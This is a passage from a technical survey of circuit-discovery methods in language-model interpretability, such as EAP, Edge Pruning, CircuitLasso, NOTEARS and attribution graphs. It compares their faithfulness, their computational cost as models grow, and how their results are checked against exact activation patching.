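EAP is fast and Edge Pruning is more faithful on complex tasks, so one could use EAP to discard low-scoring edges and then learn masks for the rest. Bhaskar and colleagues propose this as future work. The nearest precedent is Syed and colleagues' combination of EAP and ACDC, which improved on EAP alone for the docstring task.

Screening is risky because mask learning can't recover an edge that the screen has removed. In the two-edge example, EAP scores both edges 0 and discards them, leaving no circuit to find. EAP-IG would be a safer screen because its averaged gradients give both edges a positive score. A generous cutoff would also help, since EAP would only have to rank the important edges in, say, the top tenth. Mask learning could then remove the false positives and choose among redundant edges.

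Another possibility is to keep every edge and use the EAP scores to set the starting values of the masks, so that the search could still reopen an edge with a low score. But errors in the EAP scores could then persist. Li and Janson found that random starting values produced worse circuits that stayed too close to their starting point, so they started all edges at the same probability.

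## Fitting a sparse linear causal model to activations

CircuitLasso, which Yin and colleagues introduced in June 2026, records activations on a set of prompts and fits a linear structural equation model to them as observational data. Unlike the circuit methods described so far, it does not change anything inside the network or use gradients to estimate what a change would do. It is the most direct transfer of causal structure learning to circuits.

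### Activations as a data matrix

In their benchmark experiments, Yin and colleagues use the same prompts as EAP, M clean and M corrupted. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on all 2M prompts and record the activations at L locations, each a vector of d numbers.
2. Average each vector over the tokens of the prompt.
3. Stack the results into a matrix X with Ld rows and 2M columns. Sort the rows in the order in which the network computes them.
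4. Find the weights A that minimise ‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ × (sum of all |A_ij|). Hold a weight at zero unless it runs from an earlier location to a later one.
5. Infer the circuit from the weights that remain.

The score in step 4 has the same form as the NOTEARS score, but the fixed zeros replace the acyclicity constraint. As with NOTEARS, knowing the order splits the problem into separate convex regressions, each predicting one activation from those at earlier locations. Each regression is a Lasso, which is a linear regression with an L1 penalty.

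Shojaie and Michailidis (2009), in *Penalized Likelihood Methods for Estimation of Sparse High Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs*, had already shown that knowing the order of p variables reduces the search for their graph to p − 1 Lasso regressions. Their intended applications were gene networks and time series. They also proved that the plain Lasso, which CircuitLasso uses, finds the true graph only under stringent conditions, even with the right order and unlimited data. Adding a second round of fitting, with heavier penalties on weights that were small in the first, succeeds under milder conditions.

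Two steps in CircuitLasso's data preparation lose information that EAP uses. First, CircuitLasso pools the clean and corrupted prompts and ignores their pairing. EAP uses the pairing to subtract each corrupted activation from its clean partner, which cancels whatever the two prompts have in common. Second, CircuitLasso averages activations over tokens, so a signal present at only one token, such as the last, shrinks to a fifteenth of its size in a 15-token prompt.

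As in NOTEARS, the score rewards predicting every variable, so only the choice of prompts ties the graph to a particular task.

### What the weights can mean

Yin and colleagues don't claim that their equations are a true causal model of the network. They list three assumptions that such a claim would need and that a transformer meets only approximately:

- **Causal sufficiency**, which requires the data to include every common cause of two measured variables. The residual stream carries contributions that the regression leaves out.
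- **Independent noise.** The residual is only the error of the linear approximation, so it can depend on the parents.
- **Linearity.** Attention, normalisation and the MLPs are all nonlinear.

They therefore advise against reading the weights as exact causal effects. They aim for a "dependency skeleton", a map of which components influence which others.

They offer two reasons to trust the skeleton. The first is that a real dependency nearly always produces a nonzero linear weight. This is reasonable, despite exceptions such as Y = X² with X symmetric around zero, but a nonzero weight doesn't imply a real dependency. The second is that the L1 penalty removes weak associations, whether these come from omitted causes or from small real effects, which they say makes the map conservative. But the penalty also keeps strong associations whatever their source, and an omitted common cause can produce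 a strong one.

The variance-sorting criticism in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* doesn't apply to CircuitLasso because it uses a fixed order, but differences in variance can still affect which arrows the penalty removes.

### InterpBench and the empty graph

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on small transformers with known circuits from *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024). They used the 16 main synthetic models and one model of a simplified indirect-object circuit. Every method takes edge directions from the architecture, so the SHD here is the number of missed edges plus the number of spurious ones.

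CircuitLasso's average SHD over the 17 models was 3.16, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. Yin and colleagues describe this as on par with the best intervention-based methods. Missed edges made up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors, 75% of EAP-IG's and 72% of EAP's.

A graph with no edges provides a baseline for these averages. It misses every true edge and adds none, so its SHD equals the number of true edges. The 16 synthetic circuits have only 53 edges in total, so the baseline's average SHD is 3.31. The SHD averages in this table are calculated from Yin and colleagues' results for each model.

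| 16 synthetic models | Mean SHD | Missed edges | Spurious edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty graph | 3.31 | 3.31 | 0 |
| EAP | 3.08 | 2.23 | 0.85 |
| CircuitLasso | 2.35 | 1.90 | 0.44 |
| EAP-IG | 2.19 | 1.65 | 0.54 |

CircuitLasso improves on the empty graph by about one edge per model, while EAP improves on it by about a quarter of an edge. CircuitLasso beats the empty graph on 11 models, ties on 2 and loses on 3. On one three-edge circuit, each of the three methods missed every edge and added two wrong ones.

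Nine of the 16 circuits have only two edges. EAP-IG found one of the two edges in all nine. CircuitLasso found one edge and added no false ones in seven, and found neither edge in the other two. The two methods' results are therefore close, but in circuits this small, a difference of one edge is half the circuit. CircuitLasso's average error was at least as high as EAP-IG's on every synthetic model.

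EAP was the worst method on the synthetic circuits but the best on the indirect-object circuit, the only one modelled on a circuit from a real language model. The 17-model averages hide this reversal. Subtracting the synthetic results from the totals gives an SHD on the indirect-object model of about 16 for CircuitLasso, 15.7 for EAP-IG and 12 for EAP. A single model can't settle the ranking, but it suggests that the synthetic results may not carry over.

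The benchmark may also make regression look better than it is. Gupta and colleagues trained the components outside each circuit to have no effect on the output, and they write that this makes those components constant on the task's inputs. A constant can't predict anything, so a regression would never select it. In an ordinary language model, many components vary from prompt to prompt without affecting the behaviour under study, so CircuitLasso would probably find more spurious edges.

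A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso, which replaces the weighted sums with more flexible functions, lowered the 17-model average only to 2.84. Nonlinearity therefore seems to explain few of the missed edges. Yin and colleagues did not compare their method with ACDC, which did well in Gupta and colleagues' tests. They leave a comparison with mask learning to future work.

### Links between sparse-autoencoder features

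CircuitLasso is mainly meant to work with far more variables than a network has components. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express an activation vector as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set, and many of these features each respond to one recognisable concept.

Yin and colleagues used autoencoders with 32,768 features at each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. Their data were 8,551 sentences from CoLA, a collection of sentences that linguists have marked as acceptable or not. They regressed each layer's features on those of the previous layer, which gives about 1.07 billion possible edges for each pair of adjacent layers. There are nearly four times as many predictors as sentences, so many different sets of weights fit the data equally well, and the penalty strongly influences which edges appear.

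The circuit was traced backwards along large weights, starting from features that predict whether a sentence is acceptable. Some concepts persisted across layers. For example, a layer 12 feature for words ending in "-self" led back through similar features as far as layer 8. Other concepts narrowed, as in a layer 11 feature that covered "himself" but not the other "-self" forms. The circuit also linked "hunger/thirst" in layer 9 to "ate/eat" in layer 10.

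Yin and colleagues flag two kinds of suspicious edge. One runs from a feature for eating in layer 8 to the hunger feature in layer 9. They call it anti-causal because people feel hungry before they eat, but this confuses causation in the world with causation in the network. An edge in a circuit describes how the network computes one feature from another, and a network can infer hunger from a mention of food.

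The other edge, from a hunger feature in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12, is a real problem. Yin and colleagues attribute it to the two concepts often occurring in the same sentence. In one of the sentences, "He said that himself was hungry," the "-self" feature is active only at "himself". GPT-2 passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a feature that responds to "hungry" can't affect the "-self" feature at "himself". The token positions would have ruled out the influence in this sentence, but the averaging step discards them.

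The starting points of the circuit are also weakly supported. The regression was trained to predict the linguists' label rather than GPT-2's output, so it works as a probe on the features. At the best penalty, it was right on 95.7% of the training sentences but only 72.8% of the test sentences. At the heaviest penalty tried, the absolute weights added up to 0.5 instead of about 9,258, but test accuracy was still 69.1%, so a model with almost no weight did nearly as well, as the empty graph did.

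Yin and colleagues checked their feature circuits by removing features from the original language model, and got results similar to those of SHIFT, an intervention-based method. They tested the edges by setting weights to zero in the fitted linear model, which shows that the edges matter to the regression but doesn't test whether the network uses them.

In a separate experiment, Yin and colleagues used the features to reduce gender bias in a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. They identified gender-related features by hand among those with large weights and set them to zero. On Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on a gender-balanced test set rose from 69.6% to 77.5%, and to 95.1% when they also retrained the classifier. SHIFT reached 72.8% without retraining and 94.2% with it. The experiment used one layer, so it supports the choice of features but does not test edges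 between layers. Yin and colleagues present it as a demonstration of usefulness rather than a test of circuit discovery.

### A common cause upstream

The false link between hunger and "-self" is an instance of a general problem with observational data. Suppose a component S feeds two later components, A and B, and B ignores A completely:

A = 2S

B = S

If the data include A and B but not S, regressing B on A gives a weight of 0.5 before the penalty, and the graph gains a false edge. Replacing A's activation with its value from another prompt leaves B unchanged, so patching gives the edge the correct effect of zero. The gradient of B with respect to A is also zero.

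Recording S doesn't solve the problem. The regression can now fit B perfectly with either a weight of 1 on S or a weight of 0.5 on A. The L1 penalty is half as large for the second, so the Lasso keeps the false edge from A and drops the true one from S. More prompts don't help because A and S always change together, but patching can change one while the other stays fixed.

Exact copies like this are an extreme case. If A had some variation of its own, a regression that included S could separate the two given enough data. This is difficult in transformers, though, because every component depends on the same prompt and reads from the same residual stream. Components that respond to the same word can be highly correlated without passing anything to each other. High correlation between true parents and other variables is also the usual reason the Lasso fails to find the right graph.

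It is less clear how often observational patterns mislead in practice. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) grouped heads that tend to be active together, then compared the damage from removing each group with the damage from removing matched random heads. In two ordinary models with about a billion parameters each, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, removing the groups did more damage. In OLMoE-1B-7B, which routes each token through only some of its MLPs, the grouping was 3.05 standard deviations stronger than chance, yet removing the heads improved the model's loss. Xu concludes that such patterns can be used to propose a circuit but not to confirm one.

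More favourable evidence comes from models trained on gene activity in single cells. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 91% to 95% of the downstream features found by intervention also appeared in a graph based on co-activation. However, the two analyses started from entirely different source features, so their graphs shared no edges. They agree on which features receive influence, but this can't show that co-activation identifies where the influence comes from.

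### Changing a component's scale

In the example with S, A and B, the Lasso selected the false edge because A had larger values than S. The scale of a sparse-autoencoder feature is partly a convention. With the common type of encoder that Yin and colleagues used for GPT-2, doubling a feature's activation and halving its decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

Rescaling an activation doesn't change its attribution score, which is the change in the activation multiplied by the gradient. If the activation is scaled up by a factor of two, the change doubles and the gradient halves. The Lasso weight on that activation also halves, but the penalty depends only on the weight, so keeping the edge adds less to the penalty.

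With one predictor x and one target y, the effect has a simple formula. If the Lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus λ|a|, it keeps the edge only when

|ρ| σ_x σ_y > λ

where ρ is the correlation between x and y, and σ_x and σ_y are their standard deviations. The table uses ρ = 0.3 and λ = 0.1 throughout.

| σ_x | σ_y | ρσ_xσ_y | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | kept |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.06 | dropped |
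| 1 | 0.2 | 0.06 | dropped |

Yin and colleagues standardise the predictors before solving, which fixes the problem in the second row, but the third row shows that this isn't enough by itself. Unless the targets also have a common scale, or λ varies with the target, the fit is more likely to drop edges into components with small activations.

After solving, Yin and colleagues convert the weights back to the original units, so the size of a weight again depends on the scale of its feature's activations. The "-self" feature has the largest weight in the final regression, 12.3. But its activation on "He said that himself was hungry", averaged over tokens, is 0.17, so it contributes about 2.1 to the prediction. A feature with a smaller weight and larger activations could contribute more.

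For single prompts, Yin and colleagues multiply the weight by the activation to get a score that doesn't depend on the units. Apart from the sign, this score is the same as attribution patching applied to the fitted linear model, with zero as the corrupted value. Attribution patching's linear approximation is exact for a linear model, so any error comes from the difference between the fitted model and the network.

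### NOTEARS without the layer order

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) applied the NOTEARS constraint itself to activations in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*. They took 64 sparse-autoencoder features from layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium and learned a graph over them, with 226 to 260 edges, for each of three reasoning datasets of 300 examples. They attribute their acyclicity penalty to DAGMA, but the formula they give is the matrix exponential from NOTEARS.

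All 64 features come from the same layer, so the network doesn't order them. The autoencoder computes each feature directly from the same activation vector, not from other features, so the method has to choose directions for edges that don't exist in the computation. The autoencoder may even create some of the associations, because only 13 of its 256 features can be active at a time, and when one enters the top 13, another has to drop out.

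The cycle measure h ended at about 0.0005, which Meherab and colleagues treat as zero. In the earlier two-variable formula, weights of 0.15 in both directions would give that value. Meherab and colleagues count any weight above 0.01 as an edge in their evaluation, so the learned graph could still contain two-way links.

Meherab and colleagues report that setting well-connected features to zero has 5.65 times the effect of doing so to random features, compared with a ratio of 1.03 for a random choice. They calculate this effect by multiplying the changed features by the learned weights, without running the network with the features removed. Features with many outgoing edges are bound to show large effects in this calculation, especially compared with random features, which often have no outgoing edges. Meherab and colleagues mention this last problem and suggest comparing only with features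 that have outgoing edges. That would make the comparison fairer, but it would still measure the fitted model rather than GPT-2.

Mechanistic Validity's *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)*, part of a 2026 toolkit for checking interpretability claims, proposes running NOTEARS on the activations of attention heads and MLPs, then comparing the learned graph with a reference circuit using structural Hamming distance (SHD). The documentation gives no results, and the planned script for the PC algorithm is a stub.

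The proposal covers components in different layers, so unlike the concept graphs, it has a true computational graph to find. It uses NOTEARS to recover the order of components from data, which Mechanistic Validity's *C09 — NOTEARS DAG Discovery* presents as an advantage because the method needs no knowledge of the architecture. But a transformer's layer order is already known, and ignoring it brings back the problem with variances. The toolkit's guide to reading the scores includes the case where the connections are right but the directions are wrong, an error that a fixed layer order makes impossible.

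The example command uses 40 prompts, but even the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit have 650 possible directed edges between them. The toolkit warns that an edge may reflect a predictive relationship carried by the residual stream, and it recommends treating the learned graph as a hypothesis to test with activation patching.

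## What each method costs as models grow

Most of the computation in circuit discovery comes from running the network. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass takes about twice as many. The amount of computation each method requires therefore depends mainly on how many passes it needs.

In the table, N is the number of prompt pairs and E is the number of edges. EAP-IG uses m blended prompts, and second-order correction uses K steps. Mask learning takes T training steps with B prompts per step.

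| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Other work that grows with the graph | Main extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | N(E + 2) | 0 | None | Stored corrupted outputs |
| ACDC | About N(E + 2) | 0 | None | Stored corrupted outputs |
| EAP | 2N | N | A dot product per edge | Outputs from both runs, gradients at every input |
| EAP-IG | (m + 1)N | mN | A dot product per edge | As EAP |
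| Second-order correction | (K + 1)N | 2KN | A dot product per edge | The first backward pass, kept for differentiation |
| Mask learning | 3TB | TB | A weighted sum over edges in every masked pass | A separate input for every component |
| CircuitLasso | 2N | 0 | Regressions over pairs of activations | The matrix of activations |
| NOTEARS | 0 | 0 | About d³ operations per gradient step | A d × d matrix |

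The second-order row describes the joint version, which corrects all components together. Exact patching and ACDC need about the same number of passes. Exact patches are independent, so researchers can divide them among many processors, whereas each ACDC test depends on the outcome of the previous one.

### Edges grow with the square of the components

ACDC's cost is linear in the number of edges, as Bhaskar and colleagues state, and so grows roughly with the square of the number of components, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues wrote. For a model with L layers and H heads per layer, and separate query, key and value inputs, the number of edges is

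E = (3H + 1)(H + 1)L(L − 1)/2 + L(5H + 2) + 1

The formula gives 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small and 3,877,661 for CodeLlama-13B, which has 40 layers of 40 heads. Bhaskar and colleagues' figure of 3,872,820 for CodeLlama-13B matches the formula if the edges leaving the embedding are excluded. CodeLlama-13B has about ten times as many components as GPT-2 small and 119 times as many edges. The number of possible circuits grows exponentially, but ACDC does not test them all.

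The computation needed for exact patching grows faster than the number of edges because each pass also takes more computation. CodeLlama has about 105 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, so patching all its edges takes roughly 12,500 times as much computation.

Exact patching takes even more compute on finer graphs. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, for one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Exact patching would need one forward pass per node for each pair of prompts. Their GradDrop correction adds one backward pass per layer, or about half that number if the software reuses intermediate results, so the number of added passes depends on the model's depth and not on how many nodes it scores.

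### A budget for 200 prompt pairs

The next table converts the formulas into forward passes, counting each backward pass as two.

| Method | GPT-2 small | CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching or ACDC | 6.5 million | 775 million |
| EAP | 800 | 800 |
| Second-order correction, one step | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Edge Pruning | 480,000 | About 1 million |
| CircuitLasso | 400, plus the regressions | 400, plus the regressions |

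Edge Pruning's figures come from its training schedules, which don't depend on the number of pairs. On GPT-2 small, it processes 3,000 batches of 32 prompts. On CodeLlama, it runs for 6,000 steps with a batch size of 1. This probably means 32 prompts per step, because the runs used 32 processors and the software normally gives each processor its own prompts.

The number of passes EAP needs doesn't grow with the number of edges, but the number of dot products does. At CodeLlama's width of 5,120, the dot products take about 40 billion operations per token, compared with about 100 billion for the passes. On GPT-2 small, they add only about 5%. EAP therefore doesn't entirely avoid the quadratic growth, although each dot product takes a tiny fraction of the computation of a forward pass.

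### Measured times on GPT-2 small

Bhaskar and colleagues timed three methods on the indirect-object task, each on one H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia.

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 18,783 s | 40,759 s | Not run |
| EAP | 21 s | 43 s | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 s | 2,931 s | 3,042 s |

With 200 examples, ACDC took more than five hours, Edge Pruning 46 minutes and EAP 21 seconds. ACDC's running time roughly doubles when the number of examples doubles, so it would take nearly four months on 100,000 examples.

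EAP is over 100 times faster than Edge Pruning on the dataset of 200 examples but four times slower on the dataset of 100,000. EAP processes every example once, so its runtime grows with the dataset, while Edge Pruning always takes 3,000 steps and processes 96,000 examples. That is about 480 passes through the small dataset and slightly less than one through the large one. At these speeds, the two methods take equally long at about 25,000 examples.

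The software also contributes to the reversal. In the largest run, EAP took about 123 milliseconds per example and Edge Pruning took 32, although EAP needs fewer passes and no masks. Zhang and Wang timed EAP on GPT-2 small at 1.6 seconds for 100 examples on a less powerful GPU, an L40S. At that rate, 100,000 examples would take about 27 minutes, half of Edge Pruning's time. The comparison is rough because the prompts may have differed in length, but it suggests that a faster implementation could remove the reversal.

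The extra data also didn't make EAP's circuits more faithful, so a researcher could have stopped after 21 seconds with the same result. Edge Pruning's advantage on a large, varied dataset is that it can use the extra examples with almost no increase in runtime.

For small models, discovery can take much less time than evaluation. Zhang and Wang report that testing circuits of ten sizes for the *MIB* benchmark took 12 to 24 minutes, whichever method had produced the scores. Discovery with EAP takes 1.6 seconds, so speeding it up would hardly change the total.

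### Mask learning at 13 billion parameters

Bhaskar and colleagues did two runs on CodeLlama, one for each prompt format. Each run used 32 H100s for about 35 hours, or 1,120 GPU-hours, and 600 gigabytes of system memory. Together, the two runs account for nearly half of the roughly 5,000 GPU-hours they estimate for the whole project.

If ACDC's running time grew in proportion to the computation, it would need about seven years on one H100 for 200 examples. This is probably a large overestimate, because GPT-2 small doesn't use an H100's full capacity and a larger model would use it more efficiently. Edge Pruning took 47 GPU-days, which makes finding a circuit at this scale possible for a well-funded laboratory, though not routine.

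Edge Pruning's GPU time also grew faster than model size. A CodeLlama run used about 1,460 times as many GPU-hours as the 200-example run on GPT-2 small. The larger model and the probable doubling of examples account for a factor of about 210. Some of the rest must come from communication between GPUs and from gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding activations and recomputing them in the backward pass.

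The masks also add computation, because each edge contributes one vector to a weighted sum. This adds at least 20% to the arithmetic of a forward pass on GPT-2 small and at least 150% on CodeLlama. The increase is larger on CodeLlama because it has more edges per parameter.

Edge masks also increase memory use, because they let each attention head's query, key and value inputs differ. In an ordinary run of CodeLlama, all the heads in a layer read the same stream, so there are only 81 different inputs to compute, two per layer and one for the final output. With edge masks, there are 4,841. For a 64-token prompt in 16-bit precision, storing the inputs takes about 3.2 gigabytes instead of 0.05. The weights take 26 gigabytes and would fit on one 80-gigabyte H100, but training the masks also requires memory for the stored outputs and everything the backward pass needs.

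### Integrated gradients one head at a time

EAP-IG with ten steps needs ten backward passes per prompt to score every edge in the model, because it moves all the activations along one shared path. Zhang and Wang's baseline integrates the gradients for each head separately, so ten steps on Llama-3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, require 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt.

Zhang and Wang estimate that ten-step integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task, which they describe as infeasible. They didn't run it, and the estimate looks high. By their own count, the method needs five times as many backward passes as a one-step second-order correction, but 25 GPU-days is 21 to 250 times the 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours they report for that correction on their largest models.

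Exact patching is a more useful comparison because patching all 1,024 heads takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt, about a thirtieth of the computation for the integrated gradients that approximate it. Zhang and Wang had to run exact patching anyway to measure the errors. Per-head integrated gradients are useful for studying why an approximation fails, but they aren't needed to find the heads' effects. The 25 GPU-days therefore don't count against EAP-IG, which takes about a thousandth as much computation and runs easily at this size.

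The joint second-order correction also takes little time to run. On GPT-2 small, it took 5.8 seconds for 100 examples, compared with 4.9 for EAP-IG. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 179,749 edges, it took 6.1 seconds, compared with 5.9 for EAP. On GPT-2 small, five correction steps took 4.5 seconds, which is less than one step took, and Zhang and Wang don't explain why.

The reported computational savings from correcting only unreliable components are also doubtful. The reliability score contains the second-order term, so computing it for every component already produces all the one-step corrections. Skipping some of them at that point saves almost nothing. Using the score to choose which components get a multi-step correction or an exact patch can save computation.

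### CircuitLasso and the cost of regression

CircuitLasso needs only forward passes. Yin and colleagues measured an average runtime of 16.3 seconds on the 17 small InterpBench models, compared with 33.7 for EAP and 49.1 for EAP-IG, all on one A100 GPU. The nonlinear version took 3.7 times as long as the linear one, which made it slower than EAP-IG in most cases.

These times can be usefully compared only within one experiment, not with times from other papers. EAP took 33.7 seconds on average here, on models much smaller than GPT-2 small, while Zhang and Wang measured 1.6 seconds on GPT-2 small with a different GPU. Differences in data and software evidently affect the running time more than model size does.

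Yin and colleagues also derive conditions under which CircuitLasso should be faster. Suppose it records L locations of width d, and the network has S layers whose MLPs are f times wider than the residual stream. To bring the regression within ε of its best possible score, the solver needs a number of operations proportional to

M × L(L − 1) × d² / (2√ε)

where M is the number of observations. The number of tokens n doesn't appear because CircuitLasso averages over them, while EAP-IG's passes become more expensive as prompts get longer. For prompts much shorter than d, CircuitLasso is faster if

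n > L(L − 1) / (24S(2 + f)√ε)

For prompts much longer than d, the condition is n > √(L(L − 1)d / (24S√ε)).

In GPT-2 small, recording the attention and MLP output of every layer gives L = 24, S = 12 and f = 4. With ε = 0.0001, the first condition requires more than 32 tokens, about twice the length of an indirect-object prompt. With ε = 0.01, four tokens are enough. The minimum length therefore depends heavily on the precision required of the solver. The formula also underestimates the compute EAP-IG needs, since it includes only one backward pass per example. With five interpolation steps, the minimum length falls to roughly a fifth.

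The advantage shrinks as the researcher records more locations, because the regression considers every ordered pair of them. With sparse-autoencoder features, the computation also grows with the square of the dictionary size. Yin and colleagues' timing on Gemma-2-9B, 107 seconds against 908 for the intervention-based SHIFT, covers only the ranking of features at one layer, so it doesn't show how long finding a full circuit would take in a model of that size.

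NOTEARS would add a matrix exponential at every gradient step, which takes about d³ operations for d variables. If one number represents each of CodeLlama's 1,642 components, that is about 4.4 billion operations, fewer than the model needs to process a single token. But a dictionary of 32,768 features at each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers gives 393,216 variables. NOTEARS's weight matrix alone would take over 600 gigabytes, and each exponential would take about 6 × 10^16 operations. Using the known layer order avoids the exponential.

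### Sparse feature circuits

Sparse feature circuits use gradients instead of regression to connect autoencoder features. Marks and colleagues introduced them in 2024, and David, in a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication on GPT-2 small. The procedure avoids scoring billions of possible edges by choosing the features first:

1. Run one prompt and compute every feature's activation f_i.
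2. Run one backward pass from the loss and score each feature as f_i × ∂loss/∂f_i.
3. Keep the features with the largest absolute scores at each sublayer.
4. Use further backward passes to score the edges between the features that remain.

The score of an edge from i to j is

f_i × (∂f_j/∂f_i) × (∂loss/∂f_j)

This estimates how much i affects the loss through j. Both scores are attribution patching with zero as the corrupted value. The number of backward passes depends on how many features the researcher keeps, so a larger dictionary adds few. However, step 3 can permanently discard a feature, as any gradient-based screen can.

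Step 4 also needs a correction for double counting. If A feeds B and both feed C, the derivative of C with respect to A includes the route through B, so the method has to subtract that route to get the direct edge from A to C. For the edge between the residual stream before a layer and the stream after it, the method has to subtract three indirect routes: through attention, through the MLP, and through both.

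David found that the resulting circuits took little compute to find but were hard to use. For each of five prompts, he examined the feature with the largest effect on the prediction. Only two of the five features clearly matched the model's top next token, one for closing parentheses and one for the word "question". The features feeding into those two were mostly uninterpretable, and some were the same for both prompts even though the predictions were unrelated.

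He concludes that approximations made separately at each layer can't be joined into a full explanation, and that features need to span several layers. The negative result is informative, but five prompts on one small model don't isolate the cause, since poor autoencoders or errors in the gradients could produce the same confusion. He judged the circuit by whether a person could understand it, which is a different test from whether its edges have the effects the scores predict.

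### Attribution graphs and replacement models

Anthropic took the multi-layer approach in 2025. Its researchers applied attribution graphs, which describe how a model processes one prompt, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse network that imitates the model's MLPs, so they didn't trace the original network directly. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

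Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder removes one source of nonlinearity between features. For each prompt, the researchers remove two more by holding the attention weights and the scaling factors of the normalisation steps at the values they had in the original run. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear, and the input to feature j is

h_j = Σ_i w_ij f_i + e_j

Here w_ij combines all the linear routes from feature i to feature j, and e_j contains the remaining terms, including error nodes, which add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce on this prompt. The edge from i to j has the score w_ij f_i, and these scores sum exactly to the part of h_j that comes from features. One backward pass computes all the edges into a feature, so the amount of computation again depends on the number of features in the graph.

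This is a linear structural equation model like those NOTEARS fits, with the error term in place of the noise, but researchers can calculate the weights from the network instead of estimating them from data. The weights also apply to only one prompt, because another prompt would produce different attention.

The attribution is exact only for a feature's input. Suppose two features contribute +1.2 and −0.4 to a third, which passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. Its input and output are both 0.8. Removing the first feature lowers the input by 1.2, to −0.4, but lowers the output by only 0.8, to 0.

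The larger errors come from the replacement. The transcoder may compute the MLPs' outputs by a different route than the MLPs do, and the error nodes correct the result without showing where it came from. Freezing attention also leaves out any effect that works by changing where a head attends. On the indirect-object task, a graph with frozen attention would show the name being copied but not the step that selected it.

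Attribution patching uses a linear approximation that gives inaccurate estimates of effects in the original model. An attribution graph computes exact linear effects, but in a replacement model that imitates the original. This approach is easier to scale because the most compute-intensive step, training the transcoder, happens once per model, and every later prompt reuses the result. But the graph's edges are evidence about the original model only to the extent that the two models respond alike, so researchers still have to intervene on the original.

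### The largest models checked against exact patching

For each method, the table lists the largest model on which researchers compared the method's results with exact patching. It covers only the work discussed here, as of late 2026.

| Method | What they compared | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching and AtP* | Attention components and neurons at each token | Pythia-12B |
| Second-order correction | Attention heads | Gemma-2-9B |
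| Integrated gradients per head | Attention heads | Gemma-2-2B |
| EAP and EAP-IG | Scores of individual edges | GPT-2 small |
| EAP, EAP-IG and UGS | Circuits built from each method's scores | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
| Edge Pruning | Effects of removing edges already in the circuit | GPT-2 small |
| CircuitLasso | None for edges; known circuits instead | Small InterpBench models |
| Attribution graphs | Interventions on selected features only | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

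ACDC isn't in the table because it consists of exact patches. The checks on components reach models around a hundred times larger than the checks on edge scores do, because there are far fewer components than edges to patch. Gemma-2-9B has 672 attention heads but about 720,000 edges, so checking every edge would take over a thousand times as many passes as checking every head.

Researchers use the edge methods on much larger models than these. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, ran EAP-IG on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using 500 prompt pairs for each. They chose it over EAP-GP, the version with an adaptive path, partly because EAP-GP is reportedly about five times slower. They tested whole circuits and removed groups of top-ranked edges, but didn't compare the scores with exact patches of single edges. Bhaskar and colleagues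 tested only whole circuits on CodeLlama. These tests do intervene on the model, but on many edges at once, so they can't show whether each edge is as important as its score implies.

A partial check would be feasible even at 13 billion parameters. Patching 1,000 of CodeLlama's edges on 50 prompt pairs takes 50,000 forward passes, compared with 194 million for all 3.87 million edges. A uniform random sample of 1,000 edges would probably contain none of the 1,041 circuit edges. Researchers could instead patch the highest-scoring edges separately and patch random subsets of the rest to look for large effects, as Kramár and colleagues do for components.

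## Checking whether the recovered circuit is right

Researchers check circuits in four main ways. From weakest to strongest, they compare the edge scores with the results of exact patching, compare the circuit with one found by hand, measure how well the circuit reproduces the model's output on new prompts, and test whether the same method can recover a circuit built into a model. The last check has a known right answer, but it tests the method on an artificial model, not the circuit in a real one.

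### Matching scores and matching circuits

Agreement with exact patching shows that a gradient method approximates single patches well, but not that the chosen edges work together. When two edges are redundant, even perfect scores lead to the wrong circuit.

On models with too many edges to patch, researchers can compare two approximations instead. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on ten tasks in which the model judges a text. The top 200 edges from two attribution methods had an average Jaccard similarity (shared edges divided by all distinct edges in the two sets) of 42%, equivalent to about 118 shared edges. Random permutations almost never exceeded 5.8%. The paper suggests that redundancy in the model explains the remaining differences, but errors in either method could also explain them. Both methods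 also send a signal backwards through the same network, so their results can match even when both are wrong.

Even if hand-found circuits had no errors, a moderate overlap would be weak evidence about behaviour. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* tested this by running each task's circuit on the other tasks. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a category had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. The circuits for two variants of Greater-Than had a similar overlap, 0.64, and worked well on each other's prompts. At moderate overlap, then, which components two circuits share matters more than how many. Overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 across all pairs of tasks, but much of that comes from pairs with very little overlap.

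### Measuring faithfulness on new prompts

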